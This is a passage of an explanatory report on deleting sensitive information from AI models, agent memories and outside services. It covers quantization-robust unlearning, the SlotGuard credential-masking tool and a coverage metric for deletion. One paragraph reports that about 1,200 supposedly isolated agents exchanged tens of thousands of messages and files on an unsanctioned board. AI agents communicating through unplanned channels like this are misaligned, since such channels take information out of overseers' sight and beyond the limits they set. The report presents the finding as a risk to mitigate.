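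*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a better compromise. Its method adjusts selected layers and accounts for the later rounding. On MUSE, a benchmark of news and books, forgetting survived low precision much better, with comparable usefulness. The severe loss that Khan and Sohel found therefore seems avoidable, at least on other data.

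Few experiments have combined unlearning with deletion from an agent's memory. Xu, Du and colleagues describe one, called SBU, in which a medical model had 2,000 entries in a searchable memory. After the researchers removed 100 items from both the memory and the weights, searches returned none of them. The model still answered 73.0% of the questions about those items correctly, which a check of the memory alone would not have shown. The model may have worked out many of the answers from general medical knowledge.

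The reliable control is to keep sensitive conversations out of training, by contract or by filtering them out beforehand. A company that wants to train on its own transcripts could train a separate adapter on them and load it only for staff who may see everything in those transcripts. This would control access only to the batch as a whole, and removing the Leeds figure would mean retraining the adapter without it. The company would also have to delete old copies of any adapter it withdrew.

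### Other agents and outside services

If the assistant uses a model over the internet, the provider receives whatever is in the context window. Xia and Park note that a provider may keep, log or cache these transcripts even when it does not train on them. Their program, SlotGuard, runs on the user's side and replaces sensitive values before they reach the provider. A file path that contains a name becomes a placeholder that keeps the file type, and an API key becomes a fake key in the same format. When the model calls a local tool with the fake key, SlotGuard puts the real one back.

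In 200 artificial sessions containing 852 planted credentials, SlotGuard let none through, while the best alternative let through 23.5%. It also links a secret to pieces of it that turn up in later turns, which simpler replacement missed. SlotGuard's replacements keep the format of the original values, which helped agents complete their tasks. On 200 tasks with four models, agents succeeded in 89.5% to 100% with SlotGuard and 93.5% to 100% with the original text, but in only 2.5% when generic labels replaced the values.

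SlotGuard's makers ran these tests on data they planted, and they do not claim that it detects every secret. The method suits credentials because a model has to pass a key to a tool but does not have to understand it. But if SlotGuard replaced a salary of £62,000 with a fake figure, the hiring budget would be wrong.

Information can also spread between agents by routes that nobody planned. About 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, according to Willison's account of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

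A network rule that limits agents to listed services would close many such routes, if none of those services lets agents leave messages for one another. The office could also give each agent its own storage and log what the agent sends. None of these measures recovers what an agent has already passed on.

The company may not know about some outside services. Latimer expects that security chiefs who check will find developers using unvetted memory tools on their own machines or on a small shared server. An inventory would have to come before any rule, because the office cannot ask a service to delete the Leeds figure if it doesn't know the service has it.

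Even when the office knows which service holds a copy, it can usually only ask for deletion. Suppose the assistant has sent the hiring budget to a recruiter's system. The recruiter might reply that it has deleted the file, but the office cannot inspect the recruiter's backups. Xu, Du and colleagues distinguish everything a deletion request covers from the part that the operator can change and inspect. The request covers the recruiter's copy, but the office still cannot change or inspect that copy, even after the recruiter confirms the deletion. Deletion also does not undo the disclosure if somebody has already read the budget. A boundary check on the original email would have been more useful, since it could have stopped the budget from leaving.

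The survey proposes reporting how much of the ground a deletion has covered. For each route p by which the information could return, let w be its importance, z be 1 if someone has finished testing it, and b be 1 if it passed. Then

tested = Σ wz / Σ w

passed = Σ wzb / Σ w

If the office lists ten equally important routes, tests seven and finds six clear, it reports 70% tested and 60% passed. Reporting six out of seven would hide the three routes it could not test, which might all be outside services. The scores still cover only the listed routes, so a route that nobody thought of does not lower them.

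Existing experiments cover parts of this. ToolDelete, another method in the survey, removed a model's learned ability to use selected tools, lowering its score on them from 75.7 to 28.7 while its score on the other tools stayed at about 73. The researchers did not check whether earlier calls to those tools had left information in files, messages or outside services. Xu, Du and colleagues found no study that tested removal at the same time from an agent's plans, tool outputs, shared memory and independently run agents.
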